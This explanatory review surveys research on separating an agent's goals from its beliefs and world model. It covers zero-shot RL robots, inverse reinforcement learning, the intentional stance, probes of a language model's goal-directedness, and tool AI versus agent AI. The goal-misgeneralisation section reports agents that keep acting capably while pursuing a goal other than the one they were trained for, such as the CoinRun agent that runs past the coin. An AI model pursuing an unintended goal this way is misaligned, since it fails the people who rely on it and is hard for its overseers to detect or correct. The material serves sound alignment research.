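These studies suggest that "the cost" combines a choice of destination with a measure of how far each state is from it. The destination is easy to replace, but the distance depends on walls, doors and the robot's own abilities, so its measure belongs with the world model. An engineer who blocks a doorway may have to correct both the world model and the cost, even though the goal is the same.

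### Learning consequences before knowing the goal

Planning with a world model takes time because the agent works out the consequences of its actions again at every step. The agent can instead learn in advance, without any reward, the long-run consequences of each way of behaving, and apply a reward later.

Consider a corridor with three cells. The agent starts in the middle, moves left or right, and then stays at that end for ever. Later visits count for less, by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the agent moves right, its discounted number of visits to the right-hand cell, counted from its arrival, is

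$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10$$

and its number of visits to the left-hand cell is zero. Moving left gives the opposite result. The agent can learn these numbers by wandering about, before anyone has said which end is better.

Suppose the right-hand cell now gives a reward of 1 per step and the left-hand cell gives none. Moving right is worth 10 × 1 = 10 and moving left is worth 0, so the agent goes right. If someone swaps the two rewards, the same stored visits make right worth 0 and left worth 10, so the agent goes left without any new learning. An agent that has learned only the rule "go right" still goes right after the swap.

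A table of visits between every pair of states would be impossibly large for a real robot. *Forward-backward representations* compress it into two learned functions, F and B, each of which returns a short list of numbers:

$$M(s' \mid s, a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\, \rho(s')$$

M is the discounted number of visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from s′. The list z stands for the goal. Once a reward r is known, the agent computes z as an average over stored states and then values each action:

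$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}[\, r(s)\, B(s)\,], \qquad Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$$

In the corridor, two numbers per list are enough. Suppose B is (1, 0) for the left-hand cell, (0, 0) for the middle and (0, 1) for the right-hand cell, and a third of the data comes from each cell. Then F must be (30, 0) for moving left and (0, 30) for moving right, since 30 × 1 × ⅓ gives the correct 10 visits. If the reward of 1 is on the right, z is (0, ⅓), so moving right is worth 30 × ⅓ = 10 and moving left is worth 0. If the reward is on the left instead, z is (⅓, 0), so moving left is worth 10 and moving right is worth 0.

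F does not depend on z here because the first move determines everything that follows. In a longer corridor, where the agent will be in ten steps depends on its later moves, and those depend on its goal. The agent therefore has to learn during training how to act for each of a wide range of possible goals. The operator can replace the goal instantly only because the agent has already learned this.

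### A humanoid robot that accepts new rewards

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to control a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The researchers trained a network in simulation, guided by recordings of human movement, then ran the same network on the real robot without further training. An operator could set the goal by giving a target pose, a movement to copy or a reward function. Rewards for pelvis height made the robot sit or crouch, and adding a reward for raised arms to one for moving backwards made it do both at once. After a push or a fall, the robot returned to its target pose.

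The real-robot tests were demonstrations without success rates. In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the network with an idealised version that received complete information about a simulator with fixed physical properties. The deployable network was about 2% worse at copying movements, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at maximising rewards. One likely reason for the larger gap on rewards is that the robot computes z from a random sample of stored states. Different samples produced different behaviour, and for one of the two rewards examined in detail, a few samples gave very poor results.

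Only part of this robot's goal can be replaced. During training, Li and colleagues also scored the network on how humanlike its movement was and penalised it for actions such as pushing a joint to its limit. These criteria shaped the network's behaviour for every z, so an operator who wanted fast, unhumanlike movement would probably have to retrain it.

The robot also could not use a reward for moving a box, because its states described only its own body. In *I-BFM*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) added the positions of objects and the contact between hands and objects to the states. Their robot carried a box successfully in 94.3% of trials, and in 89.3% after falling over. A system that relied on a planner to generate new movements succeeded in only 1.3% of trials after falls. The robot used each new reward immediately, but Han and colleagues divided each task into a sequence of phases, such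 as lifting, transporting and releasing, and wrote a separate reward for each phase.

### Rewards that the agent cannot represent

The box is an example of a general limit. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) describes this limit mathematically. A practical z has a fixed number of entries, but there are infinitely many possible rewards, so the agent must treat some different rewards as the same goal. In the simplest case, it replaces the requested reward with the closest one that its learned features can express.

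Suppose the delivery robot's features distinguish floors but not rooms, and each floor has ten rooms that appear equally often in the data. A reward of 1 for being in room 12 then becomes a reward of 0.1 for being in any room on that floor. The robot goes to the right floor and stops in an arbitrary room, which is optimal under the new reward but not under the one the operator gave it.

The operator also has to know the reward completely. Suppose the recipient is equally likely to be in room 12 or room 14. A sensible courier would try one room and then the other. According to Ollivier, the best policy for an uncertain reward in this framework is the best policy for the average reward. The robot would treat each room as worth half a point, go to one of them and stay there, because the method gives it no reason to find out more about its goal.

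Poor data and poor sensing also cause errors. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), the ordinary forward-backward method overestimated the value of actions missing from its training data. When Jeen removed every leftward movement from the data for a maze, the agent failed to reach either of two destinations. A more cautious version, which assigns low values to untried actions, reached both. When Jeen added noise to the observations that the agent uses to compute z, the agent misidentified its task. A camera fault can therefore give such a robot the wrong goal, even if the operator stated the right one.

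### The price of keeping goals separate

In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Beren Millidge argued that engineers should expect most capable agents not to be factored. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently. Millidge distinguishes two versions of this thesis. Orthogonality in design means that engineers can build an intelligent agent with any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that an agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Millidge's argument concerns only the runtime version.

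Millidge argues that planning every step from scratch takes a great deal of computation, so engineers train agents to store the results of planning as habits or learned values, which suit only one goal. An agent that may receive any goal must also keep facts that are useless for its present one, which an agent trained for a single reward could discard. Millidge concludes that designs range from specialists that need little computation and information to generalists that need much more of both, and that we should neither expect full separation by default nor aim for it as an ideal.

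Several readers replied that the orthogonality thesis had always been about design. It says that intelligence and goals *need not* go together, which can be true even if they are entangled in most machines. Millidge agreed that the distinction between design and runtime, which had been in a footnote, belonged in the main text, and suggested "well factoredness" as a better name for the runtime property. Another reader thought that a very weak form of orthogonality was enough to make dangerous goals likely. A third suggested that models trained on human text have limited flexibility, in that they can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have.

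Later results on robots support the claim about computation. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose each action on one graphics processor. Cosmos, a world model that generates video, needed four minutes with a tenth as many candidate actions. RoboJEPA's largest model took several seconds even with many processors. BFM-Zero, which does not search, issues commands 50 times a second. These systems perform different tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide, but the gap is very large. *V-JEPA 2* proposes training a policy inside the world model to give the planner a better starting point, which is the kind of stored planning that Millidge describes. Slides by LeCun (2022) had already included a reactive mode, in which a policy acts on what it perceives without planning.

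The claim about information also fits a proof by Grimm and colleagues that each additional goal can rule out simplified world models until only the true one remains. But an agent can change goals without searching, as the humanoid robots do. Their designers did most of the computation during training, in thousands of simulated environments running at once, and accepted a limited range of goals in return.

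A comparison by Zholus and colleagues illustrates the other end of Millidge's curve. They tested π0.5, which follows written instructions and learned mostly from demonstrations, on the same arm as RoboJEPA. It succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials, about twice RoboJEPA's rate, but never lifted an object when told to. The researchers suspect this is because instructions such as "lift" are rare in the data used to adapt π0.5 to the arm. In principle, anyone could replace its goal by typing a new instruction, but its skill was concentrated on one kind of goal. The two systems differed in their training and in how they received their goals, so the comparison is only suggestive. Measuring how steep the curve is would require comparing factored and specialised agents of equal ability on the same tasks, which none of these studies did.

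### When training installs a different goal

If an agent learns its goal and skills together, it may learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent in new conditions still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the intended one, and so earns little of the intended reward.

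In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Running to the end had earned exactly the same reward in training as getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

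In another experiment, where the goals had been easier to tell apart, agents collected keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

The CoinRun agent consisted of an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor moved right, while the critic assigned high value to a particular location. A designer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

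*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the requirement that the system must also have been capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. This excludes cases where the agent was simply unable to do what its designers wanted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters for repairs. Improving an agent's world model usually makes the agent more competent, but if the part that predicts reward is biased, the agent will pursue the wrong goal more competently. An engineer may therefore be able to install a better world model, change nothing else, and still make the agent's behaviour worse.

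*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to prevent the problem by training the agent in environments chosen by an adversary, which looks for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. An agent that runs past the coin falls far short when the coin is not in its usual place, so the adversary tends to generate such levels. The method reduces misgeneralisation by improving the agent's training, but it does not produce a separate goal that could be replaced later.

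### Changing a goal inside a trained network

Researchers have also tried to find the goal in a network that has already learned one. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco's group had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three measurements of each maze, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network therefore seems to have had at least two goals, with the maze's layout affecting which one it pursued.

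About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a grid of 256 numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Eleven of the channels were active at the cheese's position. When Mini and colleagues replaced the values in those channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

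They then raised one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit worked less well for places further from the route to the top right-hand corner. Editing all eleven channels was slightly more effective. Moving the actual cheese was more effective still, so the network must have tracked it in other ways that the researchers had not found.

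Mini and colleagues describe this as retargeting the agent's goal. The edit may equally have changed the network's interpretation, so that it still seeks cheese but has a false estimate of where the cheese is. The delivery robot would also go to the wrong room if someone altered its map, but its goal would be the same. A clearer case of replacing a goal would be an edit that made the agent seek some other object, wherever that object was.

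*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports edits of a third kind. The agent had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, without being given a world model or a planner. The researchers found internal patterns that indicated which squares the agent and the boxes would cross. By adding such patterns at chosen squares, they could make the agent take a long path instead of a short one, or push a box by a longer route. These edits changed the agent's plan over an entire episode, but the boxes' targets stayed the same. The network evidently contains something like a plan that researchers can alter separately, although its designers never built a separate part for it.

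## Can an observer tell an agent's goals apart from its beliefs and its way of deciding?

It is unclear whether Mini and colleagues' edit changed the maze agent's goal or its estimate of where the cheese was. Anyone who watches an agent from outside faces the same difficulty, because the agent's actions depend on its goals, its beliefs about its situation and its way of deciding, and the observer sees only the actions.

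More observation sometimes resolves an ambiguity. For example, watching the delivery robot encounter a few striped obstacles would show whether it is saving time or distance. Other ambiguities remain even when the observer knows everything the agent would ever do.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Engineers who want a machine to learn a person's goals often use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what this method can establish when nobody knows how rational the person is. They treat a policy π as the result of applying a planner p to a reward function R:

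$$\pi = p(R)$$

The planner here covers everything between wanting and acting, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works, and only has to divide the policy into p and R.

An observer has no unique way to tell an agent's goals apart from its beliefs and its way of deciding. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A planner that ignores its reward and always returns the observed policy is enough to prove this.

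Suppose someone always takes tea when offered tea or coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann's three simplest constructions give these accounts of her:

| What she wants | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |
| Exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| The opposite | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |

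The middle row looks sensible only because she has made no mistakes. Suppose she also puts salt in her tea whenever the kitchen is dark. The same construction gives a reward of 1 to salt in the dark, so it implies she wanted salty tea. A friend would say she wanted sugar and could not see which jar she was holding.

Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best choice unchanged, but this is harmless because the order of preference also stays the same. Researchers can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. Watching the tea drinker in more kitchens would not help, because each construction in the table fits her behaviour in all of them.

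The ambiguity matters when a machine has to act on what it infers. A robot that brings her tea does as well as possible on one account and as badly as possible on another. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that the robot has no safe default. For any policy it follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and reward function.

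### Why simplicity does not help

An obvious reply is that "she wants coffee and always chooses the worst option" is a perverse theory, and that scientists prefer simple theories to perverse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply using Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of an object's simplicity based on the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a planner and reward fit the policy, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs in the table adds only a line or two to the policy, such as "ignore the reward" or "score 1 for whatever the policy does", so all three are about as simple as a pair can be.

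A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to give the size of each bias. Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of one buyer would have to divide her offer for the chocolate into a part due to liking chocolate and a part due to the digits, but her policy contains only the offer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer but don't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account.

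The case against simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward, acts as p would if given the negative of that reward. If planner p and reward R fit the policy, then −p and −R fit it too, and their description is longer by only two minus signs. Even if the true account of a person were very short, an account with the opposite goal would be nearly as short.

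Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the true account is the shortest, but only if they already knew the true account. Measures that also count running time give similar results. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not a mixture in which the tea drinker wants nothing in half of all situations and wants to do exactly what she does in the other half.

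### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call them *normative assumptions*, since these concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

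Machine learning researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If tea is worth one unit more than coffee, a person choosing between them takes tea about 73% of the time. This assumption rules out a person who always takes what she likes least. It also rules out systematic mistakes, so if the tea drinker adds salt in the dark, that counts as strong evidence that she likes salt. Some researchers start from noisy rationality and let the data adjust the planner, an approach that Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising.

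*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) shows how much inference depends on such assumptions in practice. It describes a model that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and goal from the path it takes, assuming that the agent follows a nearly shortest route to its goal. The researchers could check the model's answers because they had set the agents' mental states themselves. They do not argue that behaviour alone is enough to identify those states.

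### Bets on rain

Even if an observer knows that an agent chooses perfectly, the observer may be unable to tell the agent's beliefs apart from its values.

In Leonard Savage's decision theory, published in 1954, a rational person chooses the act f with the highest expected utility:

$$\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Here p(s) is the person's probability for state s, and u(f(s)) is the value of the act's outcome in that state. Savage proved that if someone's choices satisfy certain axioms, they fit this formula with exactly one set of probabilities. The theorem seemed to confirm Bruno de Finetti's idea that the bets a person would accept reveal how likely that person thinks an event is.

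Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why it does not. Probability and utility enter the formula only as a product, so for any other probabilities q that are never zero,

$$p(s)\,u(x) = q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is a new utility that depends on both the state and the outcome. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same value in every state, and an observer cannot test that assumption from the agent's choices.

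Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain is 1/2, but a pound is worth twice as much to her on a wet day because she will need a taxi. Ben thinks the probability of rain is 2/3, and a pound is worth the same to him in any weather. Each can choose between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £20 if it stays dry.

| | £10 if it rains | £20 if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 × 2 × 10 = 10 | 1/2 × 20 = 10 |
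| Ben | 2/3 × 10 = 6.67 | 1/3 × 20 = 6.67 |

Both are indifferent. Ann's total for any ticket is one and a half times Ben's, so they rank all possible tickets in the same order. A bookmaker who assumed that money has a constant value would conclude that both think the probability of rain is 2/3.

The bookmaker's choice of currency can have the same effect. Suppose a taxi voucher is worth £1 on a dry day and £2 on a wet one. A person who values £10 if it rains as much as £10 if it stays dry seems to give rain a probability of 1/2. If the bookmaker offers her vouchers instead, she will value ten if it rains as much as twenty if it stays dry, so she will seem to give rain a probability of 2/3. Her beliefs have not changed. To infer her probability from her bets, the bookmaker has to decide whether pounds or vouchers are worth the same to her in both kinds of weather.

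The problem applies to robots too. Suppose a delivery robot assigns a 25% probability to an obstacle being a barrier, but counts every minute three times if it is one. It will make the same choices as a robot that assigns a 50% probability and counts all minutes equally. If a camera then reports stripes, their estimates rise to 73% and 89%, but the first robot's extra weighting still exactly offsets the difference, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them learn.

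Some decision theorists have concluded that choices reveal beliefs only when the agent can influence the event. Suppose Ann and Ben each hold the £10 rain ticket, and someone offers to seed clouds, raising the chance of rain by ten percentage points. Ann would pay up to £1.25 for this and Ben only £1, because more rain also gives Ann more days on which money is worth double. But the bookmaker has to assume that both expect seeding to add the same ten points, which is again an assumption about their beliefs. Baccelli argues that influence is not the only solution, since the problem is less severe for people whose choices do not follow the expected-utility formula. An observer could also ask Ann what she believes, but would then no longer be inferring beliefs from choices alone.

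### Interpretation maps

In all these results, the observer knows only what the agent does. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) start instead from a machine's internal states and ask when an observer can consistently treat them as beliefs.

Suppose a counter monitors the automatic door in the robot's building. When somebody presses the button, the count goes up by one if the door opens and down by one if it doesn't. An observer supplies an *interpretation map*, which assigns to each count a probability distribution over hidden states of the world, and a model of how those hidden states produce the counter's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, after every input, the new count maps to the distribution that Bayes' rule would give.

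One consistent reading is that the door is either sound, opening on 60% of presses, or worn, opening on 40%. The odds that it is sound are even at a count of zero, and each opening multiplies them by 1.5. Another reading uses 80% and 20%, so each opening multiplies the odds by 4.

| Count | Probability that the door is sound (60% or 40%) | Probability that the door is sound (80% or 20%) |
|---|---|---|
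| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 69% | 94% |

Both readings obey Bayes' rule at every step. At a count of 2, the counter is fairly confident under one reading and nearly certain under the other, and nothing in its mechanism determines which reading is correct. Virgo and colleagues suggest that facts outside the mechanism might, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for.

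Consistency rules out some readings. Under the 60% and 40% model, for instance, a count of 2 cannot mean "80% sound". If a machine has finitely many states and can jump from any state to any other, whatever the input, its only consistent readings are trivial ones, in which its states carry no information about anything. But a consistent reading can still be wrong. Even if the real door opened on 95% of presses, the counter's "beliefs" would still follow from its false model.

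*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) added goals and actions. The observer also supplies a reward function, and the machine's action in each state must be the best one given the belief assigned to that state. The reward is only part of the observer's interpretation, and the machine never receives it.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the door when its counter is above zero and the stairs when it is below. If a door that opens saves as many minutes as a failed press loses, both readings of the counter describe a robot that wants to save time and chooses perfectly. But the robot's behavior also fits a reading on which it wants to waste time and believes that a door that works for people will fail for robots. Biehl and Virgo's definition allows this because beliefs need not be true. Requiring good choices rules out an agent that always takes the worst option, but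 an observer can still attribute the opposite goal by also attributing a suitable false belief.

### The intentional stance as mathematics

Dennett's intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour they help to predict. McGregor, timorl and Virgo set out a mathematical version in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025) and give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They assume that a theorist knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs, but nothing about its internal workings. The theorist attributes a *teleo-environment* to the system, an imaginary world with a signal that marks success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of at least one success in that world.

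In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually knows the environment and infers only the goal. Here the system supposedly believes in the imaginary world, so the theorist attributes the goal and the beliefs together.

McGregor and colleagues found that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. If the system never acts at random, it also has an attribution that only its behaviour satisfies, because the attribution includes a belief that any departure from that behaviour would make success permanently impossible. Under this attribution, a robot that turns left at every obstacle believes that it could never succeed after a single right turn. Random behaviour never has an attribution that it alone satisfies, because it is a mixture of non-random behaviours that would do equally well. McGregor and colleagues therefore question whether anyone can,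 in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents by testing whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal.

McGregor and colleagues also found that an agent's goal affects how its attributed beliefs change. Suppose a robot's only aim is for room 12 to receive a warning at least once. It sends a radio message, which arrives 90% of the time, and gets no confirmation. If the message arrived, the aim is already achieved, so the robot should choose its next action as if the message had failed. A theorist can therefore attribute to the robot the belief that the message failed, although the chance of failure, given the evidence, is only 10%. They call this *value-laden filtering*. Attributing beliefs this way is always permissible for an agent with unlimited memory and computing power, but not for some agents with poor memories.

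The framework provides no way to rank attributions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that saying the left-turning robot fears right turns would rarely, if ever, help explain anything, whereas Dennett's point was that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues suspect that a ranking would have to account for the limits on what a system can compute.

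### A language model in a grid

Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and work out its beliefs from there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have no such starting point with language models, because they disagree about what drives a model has, if any. A chatbot's statements are its only actions, so observers can't check them against anything else it does. The paper suggests that models which act as agents may be easier to study.

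In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. They gave it text maps of grids between 7 and 15 squares wide and asked it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its accuracy.

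In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, which it did every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Its behaviour does not show whether it has a minor goal of collecting keys, believes that this key will be useful, or plans badly when a key is nearby.

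The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small network that takes the model's internal activity and estimates what is in each square. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly using activity from before the model started its written reasoning. It placed the model's position and the goal less than two squares from their true locations on average, but was poor at finding walls. Arghal and colleagues treated the decoded map as the model's belief and checked whether the model's moves made sense on that map.

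On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures may come from a poor map rather than a lack of direction towards the goal. Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from beliefs in this way.

But the evidence for it is still weak. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicts its moves better than the decoded map does. Some of the "recovered" mistakes must be coincidences, because in open space two of the four possible moves are often equally good. When the researchers allowed for several likely positions of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count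 as optimal.

Arghal and colleagues also replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves did not change when they did this in a single layer at the points in the text where the probe had found the map. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, at certain other points in the text. The model may therefore not use the decoded map at the points where the probe found it.

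The results also depend on when researchers probe the model. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

### In the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no method of this kind can measure goals objectively. One definition they criticise, by MacDermott and colleagues, counts a mouse as directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its movements by assuming it seeks cheese. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wanders at random may behave identically. If there is cheese, a mouse heading for it may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

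An experimenter can answer each of these questions by changing the maze, for example by adding a second kind of cheese. But there is always a finer distinction that nobody has tested, so the observer has to decide how precisely to describe the goal. Some descriptions are still better than others. Assuming the mouse is competent and can smell the cheese, "it wants to avoid cheese" makes false predictions. The observer chooses these assumptions, but whether a description fits the behaviour under them is a matter of fact.

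Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system reveals its goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a mouse that finds cheese may be tracking only "something yellow". To test the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This suggests that neither goal left a common pattern in the weights of separately trained networks, or at least none that these classifiers could learn. The result has little bearing on probes like Arghal and colleagues', which decode the activity of a single network.

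### What the inside can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to discuss access to an agent's internals. Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing as if he has that pair. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. Both goals explain the call, even though they are exact opposites here.

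If Alice were a program, an observer could tell the two versions apart by reading the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" is labelled correctly. In a brain or a trained network, nobody has labelled the variables, so researchers have to work out what each one represents.

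An observer can partly tell them apart by looking at what changes each variable and what each variable changes. Suppose an engineer looks inside two delivery robots that turn back at the same obstacles. One stores a barrier probability of 25% and a weight of 3 for minutes lost at barriers, and the other stores 50% and a weight of 1. Camera reports change the probability and managers' orders change the weight, so the engineer can reasonably call the probability a belief and the weight part of the goal. If the managers cancel the extra weight, the 25% robot starts waiting because its estimate is below the one-third threshold for turning back, while the 50% robot still turns back. The engineer has to assume that beliefs respond to evidence and goals respond to orders, which is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality.

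A third robot might store only the product of probability and weight, with one number for a barrier and one for a trolley. Camera reports update both numbers correctly, and the robot makes the same choices as the other two did before the order. Even if the engineer knew everything about its mechanism, she could not tell whether it gives a barrier 25% or 50%, because it does not store belief and weight separately. Access to internals can therefore remove the ambiguity when a machine keeps the two apart, but otherwise there may be no further fact to find. Researchers do not yet know how far GPT-OSS-20B keeps them apart. The single-layer edits could have failed because its map and its goal are mixed together, or because the map is separate but spread over many layers.

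## Can useful systems be built from parts that are not agents?

An observer can more easily tell a machine's goals from its beliefs if its designers kept the two separate. Some researchers want to go further and build the most capable part of a system without any goals of its own. A navigation app is a modest example, since it plans routes very well but leaves the driver to choose the destination and drive there.

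If the parts were much more capable, such a design could fail in two ways. A part might acquire an unintended goal during training. Or a part might have no goals, but the system people build around it might still behave as an agent.

### Tools, agents and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain what he called tool AI. A tool calculates which action would best serve a stated aim and shows the result to a person, whereas an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought people who worried about dangerous AI had paid too little attention to tools.

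The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that owners of tools will be tempted to turn them into agents by letting them act alone, because a system is slower and costs more to run when a person has to approve every step. Branwen also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can then choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to spend its computing time.

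Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed another alternative in 2019. Developers would build many services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and limited time and computing power. Together, the services could do everything a single general agent could, including developing new services. A service could still be an agent within its own task, so Drexler's proposal limits the scope of each system's agency, whereas Karnofsky's leaves the action to people.

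### Four features of an agent

A scheme published in 2024 divides agency into four features. Take someone who would like a cup of tea:

- *Goals* are what the agent is trying to achieve, here the tea.
- *Implementation capacity* is the ability to act in the world, for which she has hands and legs.
- *Situational awareness* is an understanding of the world that is relevant to the goals, such as where the kettle is and what making tea involves.
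- *Planning capacity* is the ability to choose actions that further the goals, given the available actions and that understanding. She plans to go downstairs and put the kettle on.

Situational awareness is a form of interpretation, and planning is one way of making a decision. Implementation capacity adds a fourth item to the usual list of goals, interpretation and decision-making. A delivery robot that had lost its wheels could still work out that it should turn back, but it could not carry out that decision.

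People already divide these features between two systems in several ways:

| Arrangement | One side supplies | The other side supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning advisor | Goals, awareness, action | Planning | A coach; a chatbot that suggests what to do |
| Planning oracle | Goals, action | Awareness, planning | Management consultants; a company's board |
| Agentic tool | Goals, choice of task | Action, with some awareness and planning | A voice assistant that books a restaurant; an employee who builds a website to a brief |
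| Agent acting for another | Goals | Awareness, planning, action | A doctor treating a patient in a coma; the executor of a will |

The company is the strangest of these cases because the legal entity itself cannot think. It has the goal of maximising shareholder value and takes formal actions, such as appointing a chief executive. The board has a duty to pursue that goal and does the thinking, using some information from employees.

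An agentic tool needs some awareness of its own. An employee may not know why a client wants a website, but has to deal with problems that the brief did not mention. Similarly, a delivery robot sent to room 12 has to respond if it finds the corridor blocked.

The scheme claims only that the four features are *potentially* separable, meaning that some possible agents keep them apart, though others may intertwine them. This existence separability does not imply that separation takes little work or computation, or that it is useful or safe. Someone still has to build the *scaffolding*, the code or procedures that connect the parts, and give the planner all the information it needs. GPT-4 lacked that information in Physical Intelligence's robot tests. A planner that must serve any goal also tends to need more computation than one trained for a single goal.

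### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out a plan for a very capable system that only explains and predicts. They call it Scientist AI. Their analysis divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree:

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent he is.
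- *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed. A program that sorts images is not, if its training only rewards it for matching the data, but it has a preference if its designers artificially give one category twice the weight of another.
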